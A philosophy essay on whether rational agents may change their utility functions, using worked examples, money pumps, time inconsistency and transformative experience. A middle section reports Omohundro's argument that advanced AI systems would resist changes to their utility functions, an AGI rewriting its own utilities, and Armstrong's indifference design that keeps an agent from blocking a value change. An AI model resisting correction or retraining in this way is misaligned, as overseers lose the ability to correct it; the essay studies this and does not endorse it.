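# Whether rational agents may change their utility functions, and what deference to another utility function can justify

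## What it means for a utility function to change

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and what she wants. The standard version lets her beliefs change with new evidence but holds constant how much she values each complete way the world could be. Some philosophers think rationality requires this constancy, so that a person whose fundamental wants change without her having learned anything is irrational. Others think such a change can be reasonable. Understanding their disagreement requires a fairly exact idea of what a change in values is, because much of what people ordinarily call changing their mind about what they want doesn't count as one.

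### Worlds, credences and expected utility

In this literature, a world is a complete way things could be, including the whole past and future. An agent's credence in a claim is the probability she gives it, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Her utility function assigns a number to every world, with higher numbers for the worlds she prefers. These numbers don't measure pleasure, although many writers before the twentieth century understood utility that way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, uses "utility" for whatever motivates the agent, so a soldier who picks a painful death to save her comrades may be acting in line with her utilities.

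An act rarely settles which world will result, so the agent has to rate it by an average. She takes the utility of each world the act might lead to, weights it by her credence that the act would lead there, and adds up the results. That sum is the act's expected utility:

EU(act) = Σ credence(world, supposing the act) × utility(world)

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), a book about decisions by people whose values shift, Pettigrew states the rule that an act is irrational if another available act has a higher expected utility. Averaging utilities, weighted by probability, also gives a value to anything that leaves matters open, such as rain tomorrow. In Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, as *The Utility of Pleasure Is a Pain* (1992) summarises it, only complete worlds have basic utilities, and everything less specific has an expected utility.

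A supper will do as an example. Friends have invited Ines to eat with them. They are serving fish stew, with bread and cheese for anyone who would rather not have it, and she could also carry a plate home and eat alone. She cares about what she eats and whether she has company, and there is a small chance that the stew has gone off. Her utilities are these:

| What happens | With friends | Alone |
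|---|---|---|
| She eats the stew and it is sound | 13 | 10 |
| She eats the stew and it is spoiled | −27 | −30 |
| She eats bread and cheese | 7 | 4 |

Each entry covers a huge number of worlds that differ in other ways, such as tomorrow's weather in Peru. Grouping them is harmless as long as Ines is indifferent to all those other differences.

Her credence that the stew is spoiled is 0.05, so the expected utility of eating it with her friends is 0.95 × 13 + 0.05 × (−27) = 11. Bread and cheese in the same company has an expected utility of 7, so she prefers the stew.

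### Why rescaling is not a change

The figures in the table are partly arbitrary. If we double each one and add 1, sound stew with friends gets 27 and bread with friends gets 15. The expected utility of the stew becomes 23, and Ines still makes the same choice. Pettigrew compares this with temperature: Celsius and Fahrenheit readings differ but represent the same heat, because we can convert either into the other by multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant. It makes no sense to call one city twice as hot as another, or to say that Ines values one evening twice as much as another, because these ratios depend on the scale. But ratios of differences don't. The step up from bread with friends to sound stew with friends is twice the step from bread with friends to sound stew alone, both on the original scale (6 against 3) and on the new one (12 against 6).

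Changing the zero point or unit of a utility function changes only the notation. If Ines said that everything now mattered to her twice as much as last year, a decision theorist would assign her the same utility function as before.

A utility function can also change while the order of the worlds stays the same. Suppose her friends' company comes to add 5 to Ines's evening where it used to add 3. The left-hand column now reads 15, −25 and 9, and all six entries keep their old order. But her preferences over gambles have changed. She used to be indifferent between bread with her friends and a coin toss between sound stew alone and bread alone, since both were worth 7. Now she prefers the bread with her friends, which is worth 9, while the toss is still worth 7. No multiplying and adding turns the old table into the new one, so her utilities have changed, though only slightly.

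### Two ways to stop wanting the stew

Before Ines sits down, the cook tells her that the refrigerator failed overnight and the fish is bad. Her credence that the stew is spoiled rises from 0.05 to 1, and the expected utility of eating it drops from 11 to −27, so she asks for the bread. A weaker warning could also have changed her choice. If p is her credence that the stew is spoiled, eating it with friends has an expected utility of 13 − 40p, which is less than the bread's 7 when p exceeds 0.15.

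In ordinary speech her preference has changed, but the numbers in the table are the same. She always ranked sound stew above bread, and bread above spoiled stew. The change is in a derived preference, a preference between options that leave something open, which depends on credences as well as utilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise with the same structure. Someone wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing about the free beer. Their basic desires may not have changed at all, even though their desire for the invitation changed twice.

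Now suppose that the cook says nothing and the fish is probably fine, but over the winter Ines has come to like eating alone more than eating in company. The 3 points that company used to add now go to solitude, so the two columns of the table trade places. Her credence about the stew is still 0.05, but eating it with friends falls from 11 to 8, eating it at home rises from 8 to 11, and she carries her plate home. No fact about the fish or the friends explains this change, because the worlds she is comparing already differ in nothing she cares about except company. Her ultimate preferences, which are her preferences between worlds, have changed. No further information about the world could alter these preferences, because information bears only on which world is actual. Many decision theorists hold that a rational agent's ultimate preferences never change. This is the fixity requirement,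 which the philosopher Brian Hedden discusses under the name Utility Conditionalization.

News can make it a little harder to tell whether a change is derived. Suppose the news that an old friend had died helped turn Ines solitary. Whether the change is derived depends on how she previously ranked the worlds in which that friend dies. If she already preferred those in which she then keeps to herself, she only learned that she was in a world where the friend dies, and her new habits follow from utilities she had all along. If she had the opposite preference, the news changed the utilities themselves, much as a blow to the head might have. Hardly anyone has settled such rankings in advance, so real cases can be hard to classify.

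### Whole histories as the objects of preference

Some apparent changes in values disappear once we specify what the utilities are assigned to. Pettigrew imagines ordering ice cream on a Monday for delivery on Friday. He enjoys lemon sorbet more than dark chocolate on Mondays, but prefers the chocolate by Friday. The more natural description is that he values the pleasure of eating throughout and only the flavour that provides it varies, though one could also say that his values change during the week. On both days, he ranks a world where he has lemon on Monday and chocolate on Friday above a world with the two swapped.

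This works because a world specifies when each event happens. If we assigned utilities to momentary states, such as "eating lemon sorbet", we would have to say that he changes his mind.

The same point applies to someone who goes from state A to state B, then to C, then back to A, paying something at each step. Judged by states alone, she looks confused or fickle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each exchange she likes. A dealer swaps her A for C, the C for B and the B for A, and she leaves with the stamp she brought and 30 cents less. Philosophers use such "money pumps" to argue that circular preferences are irrational. But *Preferences* points out that the argument assumes she would always accept some loss for the next exchange, whatever exchanges came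 before. Someone who wants to live by the sea, then in the mountains, then in a big city, and then to come home does care what came before. She ranks the history in which she takes the tour and pays the fares above the one in which she never leaves. If she ranks them this way before setting out and still does once she is home, her utilities have been constant, and she has spent her money on something she wanted.

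It is easy to overuse the explanation that an agent's utility function stayed constant. If histories can be described as finely as one likes, one can invent a constant utility function to fit nearly any sequence of behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore seldom proves that ultimate preferences have changed. The test is whether the agent ranks the same two histories differently at different times.

By that test, some people who seem steady have changed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent who would rather have 10 units of pleasure today than 11 tomorrow, but would rather have 11 units in five days than 10 in four, because a day's delay hardly bothers her when it is that far off. On Monday, she ranks a history with 11 units on Saturday above one with 10 on Friday. On Friday, the 10 units are available today, so she prefers the history with 10. She has followed the same rule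 of thumb all week, favouring what is close at hand, but her ranking of the two histories has reversed. The notes call this time inconsistency. It is a change in ultimate preferences, even if she would say she hasn't changed at all.

### Undergoing a change, choosing it, and expecting it

Discussions of changing values often conflate three questions: whether a rational agent's values may change, whether she may choose to change them, and how she should act when she expects them to change.

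Undergoing a change in utility function raises the question of whether it is irrational to have one set of ultimate preferences at one time and another set later. This question arises even when nobody has chosen the change. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band and cared most about the emotional side of life, then abruptly lost interest in all that and wanted to study particle physics. Whether her earlier and later selves fit together as the history of one rational agent does not depend on whether she saw the change coming.

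Choosing to change one's utility function is an ordinary decision, whose consequences the agent can rate by her present utilities. Suppose Ines likes company, and someone offers her a prize worth 20 points to her if she takes a pill that will make her prefer solitude for her next six suppers. She will then eat alone six times, losing 3 points each time by her present utilities, or 18 in all if the losses simply add up. She should take the pill. But this shows only that taking the pill is worthwhile. A large enough prize would also justify taking a pill that made her believe the moon is hollow, but it would not make that belief any more reasonable. The article *Persons and Preferences* maintains that in certain puzzling choice situations it is rational to change one's preferences, and that people are able to do it. Some doubt the second claim, because they find it hard to believe that anyone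 can so easily come to want what she dislikes. There are also more ordinary ways to change one's preferences. Pettigrew's Giang, who values seriousness and wishes he had a little more time for frivolity, can spend more evenings with his friend Gail and wait for her tastes to influence his.

An agent who expects her utilities to change must decide which of them to act on. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, is choosing between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly above self-direction, so the conservation job suits her better now. But police work would probably teach her to value conformity much more, and it would then fit her new values slightly better than conservation fits her present ones. She could decide by her present values, the values she would acquire, or a mixture of the two. Pettigrew argues for a weighted average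 of the utilities an agent has at different times. He also considers the reply that there is no problem to solve, because Aneri's present utilities already include whatever regard she has for her later self. He grants this to anyone who thinks utilities merely summarise an agent's preferences. But he thinks utilities are real mental states that give rise to preferences, so he distinguishes the utilities she has at each moment from the ones she should decide with.

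His answer leaves open whether Aneri's change would be rational. Someone convinced that ultimate preferences should never change may still foresee that hers will, and she has to plan for it.

On one proposal, an agent may rationally replace her utility function with another if, judging by her current utilities, she would rather have her decisions made with the other one. Preferring that someone else's credences or utilities be used to make the choice is called practical deference. Theoretical deference is adopting those credences or utilities as one's own on learning what they are. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), the two coincide for credences under standard conditions, so an agent adopts an expert's credences on learning them if and only if she would willingly delegate her decisions to that expert. The proposal depends on whether anything similar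 holds for utilities.

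## Why utilities over worlds are held to stay fixed

Lenman (2017) reports in *Reasons without Humans* that Brian Hedden states but rejects the fixity requirement, which is that a rational person's ultimate preferences never change. Hedden (2017) thinks a person's attitudes at other times have no special bearing on what rationality requires of her now. But most decision theorists accept a close counterpart of the requirement in the theory of belief, and the two rest on similar arguments.

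### The counterpart for belief

The counterpart is conditionalization, the standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence. When an agent learns E, her new credence in any claim H should equal the credence she previously gave H on the supposition that E is true:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

Hedden explains in *Time-Slice Rationality* that an agent applies the rule by dropping her credence in every world where E is false to zero and scaling up the rest in proportion until they add to 1.

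Suppose Ines, whose credence that the fish stew is spoiled was 0.05, also has credences about how it will smell:

| | Smells odd | Smells fine |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Sound | 0.06 | 0.89 |

She lifts the lid and the stew smells odd. That rules out the right-hand column, and the remaining probabilities of 0.04 and 0.06 scale up to 0.4 and 0.6. Sound stew with her friends has a utility of 13 and spoiled stew −27, so eating it now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × (−27) = −3. She asks for the bread and cheese, which has a utility of 7.

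As with the cook's warning, only her credences have changed. If u is her utility function over worlds, the value of an option A after she learns E is

V(A after learning E) = Σ P₀(world | E, supposing A) × u(world)

According to the fixity requirement, a rational agent's preferences can change only when evidence shifts her credences over worlds, which changes the preferences derived from them. Her utility function u stays the same.

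An agent who conditionalizes and keeps her utilities can expect evidence to change the value of an option, but she can't expect it to raise or lower that value on average. If the stew had smelled fine, Ines's credence that it was spoiled would have fallen to about 0.011, and eating it would have been worth about 12.56. Her credence in an odd smell was 0.1, so the weighted average of the two later values is 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 12.56, or about 11, which is what the stew was worth to her before she lifted the lid. If Ines predicts that supper with her friends will be worth 3 points less to her by spring, whatever she learns in the meantime, she is predicting either a change in her utilities or a mistake in her reasoning.

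Both requirements appeal partly because fluctuation looks irrational. Hedden describes Fickle Frank, a physicist who favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without any new evidence. Frank's evidence supports some interpretations better than others, so he must be misjudging it for much of the day. Someone who wanted company at breakfast, solitude at lunch and company again by teatime, having learned nothing, might seem just as confused, but it is less clear that they would be misjudging anything. On a view usually traced to David Hume, reason places no constraints on what a person ultimately wants. Anyone who holds that view and wants to defend fixity needs an argument that doesn't rely on the comparison with belief.

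### A two-day money pump

One such argument is that an agent whose utilities change can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose Ines has a voucher for supper delivered to her home on Saturday. A broker has a place at her friends' table that evening, with the same food. On Monday she values the place 3 points above the voucher, but on Tuesday she values the voucher 3 points above the place. A dollar is worth 1 point to her on both days.

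On Monday she pays the broker $1 to swap the voucher for the place. On Tuesday she pays him $1 to swap back. She now has the voucher she started with and is $2 poorer.

| | By Monday's utilities | By Tuesday's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| No trades: the voucher | 0 | 3 |
| First trade only: the place, $1 poorer | 2 | −1 |
| Both trades: the voucher, $2 poorer | −2 | 1 |

The stamp collector who paid 30 cents to get her own stamp back had circular preferences at a single time. Ines's preferences are consistent on each day, but she loses money because they reverse between days. On both days she ranks making no trades 2 points above making both. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, calls such a series of actions a tragic sequence, meaning that at every stage the agent would prefer to be carrying out some other sequence that was open to her.

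Philosophers have defended conditionalization in the same way. Hedden cites an argument by David Lewis that if someone updates her credences by any other rule, a bookmaker can offer her bets at different times, each of which looks good to her when she takes it, that together guarantee a loss. If a guaranteed loss shows that her update rule is irrational, it is natural to conclude that changes in utility that guarantee a loss are irrational too.

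### Foreseeing the reversal and binding oneself

The broker makes his $2 only if Ines ignores on Monday what she will do on Tuesday. If she knows that her preference will reverse and that he will come back, she can see that the first trade will lead to the second. She is then choosing between losing nothing and losing $2, so she refuses the first trade and keeps both the voucher and her money. This is backward induction, in which an agent works out her last choice first and makes the earlier ones in light of it. Her utilities still change overnight, but nobody profits from it. If she could not have foreseen the change, we could blame her loss on ignorance.

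By Monday's utilities, she can do even better if she can stop herself from trading back. Suppose the broker will make the place non-transferable for an extra 50 cents. Paying $1.50 for a place she can't give up is worth 1.5 points to her on Monday, which beats refusing. On Tuesday she will rate that outcome at −1.5 and wish she had kept the voucher, which she will then rate at 3. Binding herself protects her from paying twice, but it gives Monday's preference priority over Tuesday's. The risk of exploitation is no reason to favor either preference, because giving Tuesday's priority and keeping the voucher would protect her just as well.

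*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) discusses an agent that multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday it values 16 units on Tuesday at 8 and 30 units on Wednesday at 10, so it plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. A naive agent of this kind keeps making plans and abandoning them, while a sophisticated one expects this and takes precautions. For example, someone who keeps putting off cleaning their room might promise a roommate $1,000 if it isn't done tomorrow.

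A program that could rewrite its own utility function could also solve the problem by replacing the multiplier with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the rewriting. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two rewards get the same multipliers as on Monday, 1/2 and 1/3, and the agent waits for the 30. It made its utilities constant because doing so ranked higher under its Monday utilities. But Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might not bother, including that it might find it easier to restrict its later choices directly or might dislike altering itself.

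Foresight doesn't always prevent the loss. Hedden retells Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman, a fervent leftist at 20 who knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can now sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing ones. The young man prefers to sign whatever his older self will do, because the contract will either offset a right-wing donation or leave the left better off. The older man will prefer to donate whether or not the younger one signed. The two donations cancel out, and at both ages the nobleman would rather have kept the money. Predicting the second donation doesn't give him a reason to withhold the first, so he would need some way to bind his older self to avoid the loss.

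### Whether the loss is anyone's mistake

Some agents with changing utilities therefore lose money they would have preferred at every point to keep. But at both 20 and 60, the nobleman made the better choice by the utilities he had at the time. If two strangers, one on the left and one on the right, had each given $50,000, their donations would also have cancelled out. We might regret the waste, but we wouldn't call either stranger irrational for disagreeing with the other's politics. The exploitation argument works only if there is some reason to judge the nobleman more harshly for making both donations himself.

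Hedden argues that the rational "ought" applies only to an agent's options, and that her options at a given time are the decisions she can make then. On Monday, Ines can decide whether to make the first trade. She can also resolve to refuse the second, but she will have to decide again on Tuesday. She never faces a single decision between making both trades and making neither. So we can criticise each decision as irrational, but not the sequence. According to Lenman, Hedden compares stable intentions to a good memory, in that people are fortunate to have them but not irrational if they lack them.

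Even someone who rejects Hedden's account of options can doubt that a loss over time reveals a fault in the preferences behind it. In a case he discusses, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to a woman one by one. She goes to Hell if she eats infinitely many slices, and to Heaven otherwise. She wants above all to go to Heaven, and after that to eat as much apple as she can. No single slice can make the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she is better off eating each one, whatever she does about the others. She eats them all and goes to Hell, although her preferences never changed and nothing is obviously wrong with them.

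Even if infinite cases are too strange to learn from, as a defender of fixity could say, the money pump argument still needs a further premise in finite cases, that a rational person's choices at different times must not add up to a sequence she disprefers at every one of those times. Someone who accepts this premise already thinks that rationality requires coordination between a person's earlier and later selves, which is most of what the money pump was supposed to establish.

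Even specialists who rely on money pumps mostly don't use them to argue that utilities should stay constant over time. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses them to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. His chapters cover acyclicity, completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, but not constancy over time. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doesn't think money pumps can justify all of those axioms. Continuity implies that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, she will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough. Someone who refuses every such gamble violates continuity. Bales shows that, given some further assumptions, she would pay a penny to remove any risk of C, however small. This is peculiar, but she isn't certain to lose, since the penny buys her protection against something she dreads.

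### Judging a change by one's present utilities

An agent may have reason to resist a change in her utilities even if nobody is trying to exploit her. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He imagines an arsonist who alters a book-loving agent's utility function so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would then destroy books instead of collecting them. That would be a disaster by the agent's current utilities, so it will go to great lengths to keep the arsonist away.

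The argument applies to small changes as well as extreme ones. Let u be the agent's present utility function and v some alternative. In any decision problem, the option that maximises expected u has at least as much expected u as the option that maximises expected v. Suppose the agent's credences will be the same under either function, and her utilities affect the world only through her choices. Then by her present utilities she can't gain from switching to v, and she will lose if v ever leads her to choose an option with lower expected u. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist attempts to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The second assumption can fail, for instance if someone pays the agent to change, and then the change may be worth making.

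This explains why agents might try to keep their utilities, but the fixity requirement is a claim about which utilities it is rational to have. If the arsonist succeeds despite the agent's best efforts, the agent hasn't reasoned badly. It now wants to burn books, and it will resist anyone who tries to restore its old utilities, since loving books again would lead it to burn fewer of them. Omohundro's reasoning supports keeping whatever utilities an agent currently has, so it can't show that the book burner is less rational than the book lover was, or that someone like Blandine, who turned from music to physics without having planned to, did anything wrong.

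### Agents designed not to resist

Omohundro describes his drives as tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) investigates how a designer might counteract the drive to preserve the utility function.

He starts with an agent that is split evenly on whether it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it can ask its programmer, whose answer will settle the matter. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths. By its present, evenly divided values, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, so asking has an expected value of 1 and the agent prefers not to find out. If it instead rates each result by the values it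 would have after hearing the answer, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths 3, so asking has an expected value of 2 and the agent asks.

Whether the agent welcomes the answer therefore depends on how it evaluates its later choices. But calling this a change in ultimate preferences would be a stretch, because we can describe the second agent as having had one utility function all along, which rates each world by whatever values are correct in that world. By asking, it only learns which world it is in.

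Armstrong's other design does involve a change. The agent maximises u until it receives a signal, and from then on it maximises v. An ordinary agent would try to block the signal, for Omohundro's reasons. To prevent this, Armstrong gives it the following utility function after the signal, leaving out a constant carried over from any earlier changes:

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails)

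E stands for the agent's expectation. The signal has a tiny chance of failing, so that the last term has a value. Suppose the book lover expects to save 100 books if the change fails and to burn 40 if it happens. After the change, its expected utility will be 40 − 40 + 100 = 100, the same as without the change. If the agent could arrange to have 70 books to burn, the sum would be 70 − 70 + 100, which is still 100. So it gains nothing by blocking the signal, hastening it or stockpiling books. Once the signal arrives, the two correction terms are constants that no longer affect its choices, and it burns as many books as it can. Armstrong proves that such an agent behaves exactly like a u-maximiser before the change and a v-maximiser after it, provided that the utilities it can achieve are bounded.

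A drawback of this indifference is that, before the signal, the agent behaves as if the change will never happen. If it can save 10 books today or 12 next week, and the signal is due tomorrow, it will wait for the 12 and end up saving none. An ordinary book lover who saw the change coming would save the 10 today. Armstrong also points out that his agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. And it is indifferent only to changes that come through the prescribed signal, so it would still fight off an arsonist who tried to change its utility function by another method.

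This agent doesn't simply love books, because the correction terms are part of what it maximises. But expected utility theory allows an agent to have Armstrong's utilities, so an agent can maximise expected utility without defending its current utilities. Whether it resists change depends on which utilities it has. Armstrong has only removed the incentive to prevent the switch from saving books to burning them, which doesn't show that the switch is reasonable.

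### Whether the definition settles the matter

Some people think these arguments are unnecessary because, by definition, a utility function can't change. Miller and Yampolskiy, for example, argue that an agent can't be content with its future self making choices its present self objects to. A utility function captures everything the agent is trying to maximise, including how much weight it gives to different times. If the agent were content with the weights it will use later, those would already be its weights.

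This is right about the agent's attitudes at a single time. On Monday, Ines's utility function rates every world, including those in which she later prefers solitude. If she approves of how some of those worlds turn out, their utilities already reflect her approval. But it doesn't follow that she must assign the same utilities on Tuesday.

A bolder version of the view is that anything that changes was never the agent's real utility function. If we used the term that way, utility functions would be fixed by definition, but we would have to ask whether a rational agent must have one. Ines would still rank the same two Saturdays differently on Monday and Tuesday, and we would still want to know whether that was irrational.

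If the theory required utilities to stay constant, we would expect to find that requirement in its axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences between prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and some third prospect to a gamble between B and that prospect at the same odds. Continuity, as we saw, limits how far she can go to avoid a risk. If her preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility.

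None of these axioms relates an agent's preferences at different times. Ines can satisfy all four on Monday and again on Tuesday. If we combine her preferences from both days, we get a violation, because she then prefers the place to the voucher and the voucher to the place. But we could get the same contradiction by combining her preferences with her neighbour's. Combining the two days' preferences makes sense only if they have to belong to a single ordering, which is what the fixity requirement was meant to establish. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls a requirement irreducibly diachronic if a person can break it without breaking any requirement on how she is at a single time. The fixity requirement seems to be of this kind.

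Discounting is another example. Economists usually multiply the value of a reward t days away by δᵗ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Each day, the multiplier for every future reward grows by the same factor, 1/δ. This only rescales the agent's utilities for those rewards, so her ranking of them stays the same. Under the other formula, 1/(1 + t), the multipliers for Tuesday and Wednesday are 1/2 and 1/3 on Monday, but 1 and 1/2 on Tuesday. Their ratio rises from 3:2 to 2:1, which is why the agent stopped preferring the 30 units. Both kinds of agent can satisfy the axioms on each day. Miller and Yampolskiy note that Paul Samuelson, who proposed the usual formula, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary. They conclude that an agent whose preferences reverse over time may still be rational by economists' own definition.

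### Wanting to be steady

The axioms allow an agent to change her utilities, but she may have her own reasons not to. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that even the ordinary requirements of decision theory bind only agents who want a certain kind of stability. Many decision theorists regard their subject as a theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of taking the best means to one's ends. They usually judge an agent's choices by her preferences between complete outcomes or gambles. Thoma thinks we should judge choices by the agent's more basic desires for particular features of outcomes, such as having company or keeping her money.

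By that standard, falling for a money pump is a mistake because the stamp collector wanted the 30 cents she lost. But she could have kept the money by giving up her circular preferences, by acting against them at the crucial trade, or by changing them for an afternoon and then going back to them. Her basic desires may not favour any one of these solutions. They may also be compatible with several different rankings of the stamps, so they don't always determine which preferences she should have.

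The alternative solutions do require her to give up some stability. Thoma interprets preferences as dispositions to choose, and some people want their dispositions to stay the same over time and across different kinds of choice. Someone who wants this would frustrate her own desire if she acted against her dispositions or changed them whenever she met a dealer. Instrumental rationality may then require her to have well-ordered preferences and to maximise with respect to them. Thoma concludes that, for anyone without this desire, instrumental rationality permits more than the standard theory does.

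Thoma's argument is mainly aimed at these ordinary requirements, but it also makes it harder to use money pumps to show that utilities must stay fixed. If the threat of exploitation gives someone a reason to have orderly preferences only when she already wants to be steady, it can hardly require people who don't want to be steady to keep their utilities constant. Ines may well want to be steady, since her friends buy fish for her every Saturday and she likes being someone they can rely on. That gives her a reason to resist a sudden taste for solitude, or at least not to act on it. But her wish to be reliable is itself one of her values, and it could fade over the winter along with her taste for company. If it did, Thoma's argument would give her no reason to bring either back.

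## Arguments that ultimate preferences may rationally change

### Treating earlier selves as other people

Brian Hedden's case against the fixity requirement begins with disagreements between people. Hedden contrasts Fickle Frank, a physicist who keeps changing his mind though his evidence stays the same all day, with a dozen physicists at a conference who defend a dozen interpretations of quantum mechanics. Frank looks irrational and the physicists don't. Hedden points out that the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, and thinks that if they all had the same evidence, they would have to agree too. He therefore denies that the contrast shows that a person has to agree with her earlier self in a way that she doesn't have to agree with a colleague.

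He calls his view time-slice rationality, where a time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. He claims that the attitudes someone ought to have now don't directly depend on her attitudes at other times, though those can matter indirectly, for instance because she remembers them. He also claims that her beliefs about what she used to think, or will think later, should count for no more than her beliefs about what other people think.

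One of Hedden's arguments comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine in New York scans a woman, vaporises her body and builds one duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. But once we know what evidence the Los Angeles duplicate has, we can work out what she ought to believe without settling who she is. Hedden makes this argument about beliefs, but it carries over easily to preferences. If the original woman loved company and the duplicate prefers solitude, the duplicate violates the fixity requirement only if she is the same person. It would be strange if the rationality of her preferences depended on that.

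His other argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's perspective on the world, and that this perspective consists of one's present mental states. Suppose that over the winter Ines came to prefer eating alone, and that she has forgotten she ever liked company. She has broken the fixity requirement, but she could not now discover this by examining her own mind. According to Lenman, Hedden objects that conditionalization is conservative for no good reason, because it gives weight to what a person believed before she got her new evidence. The fixity requirement gives the same kind of weight to what she used to want.

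A defender could try to avoid the identity puzzles by requiring constancy between psychologically continuous stages, whether or not they belong to the same person. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees, and that it is hard to see how a precise requirement could account for those degrees. He also asks why continuity should matter at all, since what someone ought to believe depends only on things that bear on the truth.

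That last reply is less convincing for preferences. If ultimate preferences don't aim at truth, something else may matter in assessing them, such as how they fit into a life. Lenman points out that for Aristotle the end of practical reason is flourishing, an enduring condition, and that for Hume it may be a life one can survey as a whole with approval. Someone who holds such a view has reason to care how this year's wants fit with last year's. But the wants needn't be the same, because one can approve of a whole life that includes a change of direction.

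### Without the requirement, what is wrong with fluctuation?

If past preferences have no authority, we need another explanation of why preferences shouldn't fluctuate wildly. To provide one, Hedden tentatively defends a uniqueness thesis in his book chapter "Replacing Diachronic Principles" (2015), on which only one set of ultimate preferences is rational in any given situation. He argues that a person ought to prefer A to B just in case she believes that A is better, so if her evidence settles what she should believe about goodness, it also settles what she should prefer. If her preferences fluctuate while her evidence stays the same, they must then be irrational some of the time.

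A defender of fixity can reply that most people who doubt the requirement can't use this explanation, because they think, with Hume, that many sets of ultimate preferences are rational. As Hedden's chapter acknowledges, anyone who thinks this and also thinks that wild fluctuation is irrational needs a principle about how attitudes at different times should fit together. If we reject both fixity and uniqueness and add no other principle, Ines can reverse her preferences at every meal without being irrational.

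Uniqueness is also hard to believe. Hedden argues that fundamental moral truths are knowable without evidence and that an ideally rational agent would be certain of everything knowable in that way, so she would be certain which of any two worlds is better. Lenman finds this argument far too quick and doubts that there are interesting moral truths of this kind that don't depend on human nature and society.

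Even if uniqueness is true, it gives only limited support to changing values. Hedden favours a strong version on which the one rational set of ultimate preferences doesn't depend on evidence. On this version, a perfectly rational agent would never change her ultimate preferences, so she would satisfy the fixity requirement. Ines's change could at best correct an error. If solitude is better than company, she was wrong before the winter and is right now. If company is better, she was right before and is wrong now. If they are equally good, she should have been indifferent all along.

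A less demanding option is to judge how a person's attitudes change. Podgorski (2016), replying to Hedden, defends requirements on the processes that lead from one attitude to another, which he distinguishes from requirements on mere changes in attitude. Lenman's example of Professor Lucky helps explain the appeal of this approach. She forms all her beliefs and makes all her decisions by a random procedure, and by a fluke gets every one right. She meets every requirement that concerns only whether her attitudes are correct at each moment, but we would hardly call her rational. A requirement on processes could explain why. Such a requirement could also rule out changing one's wants at random while permitting a change after long thought, but to apply it we would need to know which processes are acceptable.

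### Becoming a parent

Having a child often changes what people care about, and hardly anyone thinks that new parents are irrational for that reason. The philosopher L. A. Paul drew attention to such cases in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), which distinguishes two kinds of transformation. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. The entry "Transformative Experience" in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian, a fruit that some people say smells like dead rats. You can't tell from such reports how you will value the taste. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core values and priorities, and becoming a parent is usually transformative in both ways.

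A defender of fixity can reply that the new parent has learned what parenthood is like and that her ultimate preferences haven't changed. Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* shows how this works for epistemically transformative experiences. Pettigrew has never eaten Vegemite, and someone offers him a coin bet that wins him a piece of toast with Vegemite on heads and costs him £1 on tails. He doesn't know how much utility to give the toast, but he can treat this as uncertainty about the world by dividing the outcome "heads" into one in which he values the toast highly and one in which he doesn't.

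Suppose he has a credence of 0.6 that the toast is worth 5 to him and 0.4 that it is worth −3. Suppose also that losing £1 is worth −1 and refusing the bet is worth 0. The toast has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−3) = 1.8. The bet is worth 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.4, so he should accept it. His utilities for the more finely described outcomes stay the same, and if he wins, he learns from the first bite which of those outcomes is actual.

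Paul objects that the credences in such a calculation come from statistics about other people, which makes the decision inauthentic. Pettigrew replies that he uses the statistics only as evidence about himself. If 70% of parents in a survey valued parenthood highly, he might be 70% confident that he would too. But he would abandon that estimate if he discovered that those parents' values differed drastically from his in every other respect. Even if Paul is right that this is a poor way to choose, it doesn't follow that the chooser's ultimate preferences have changed.

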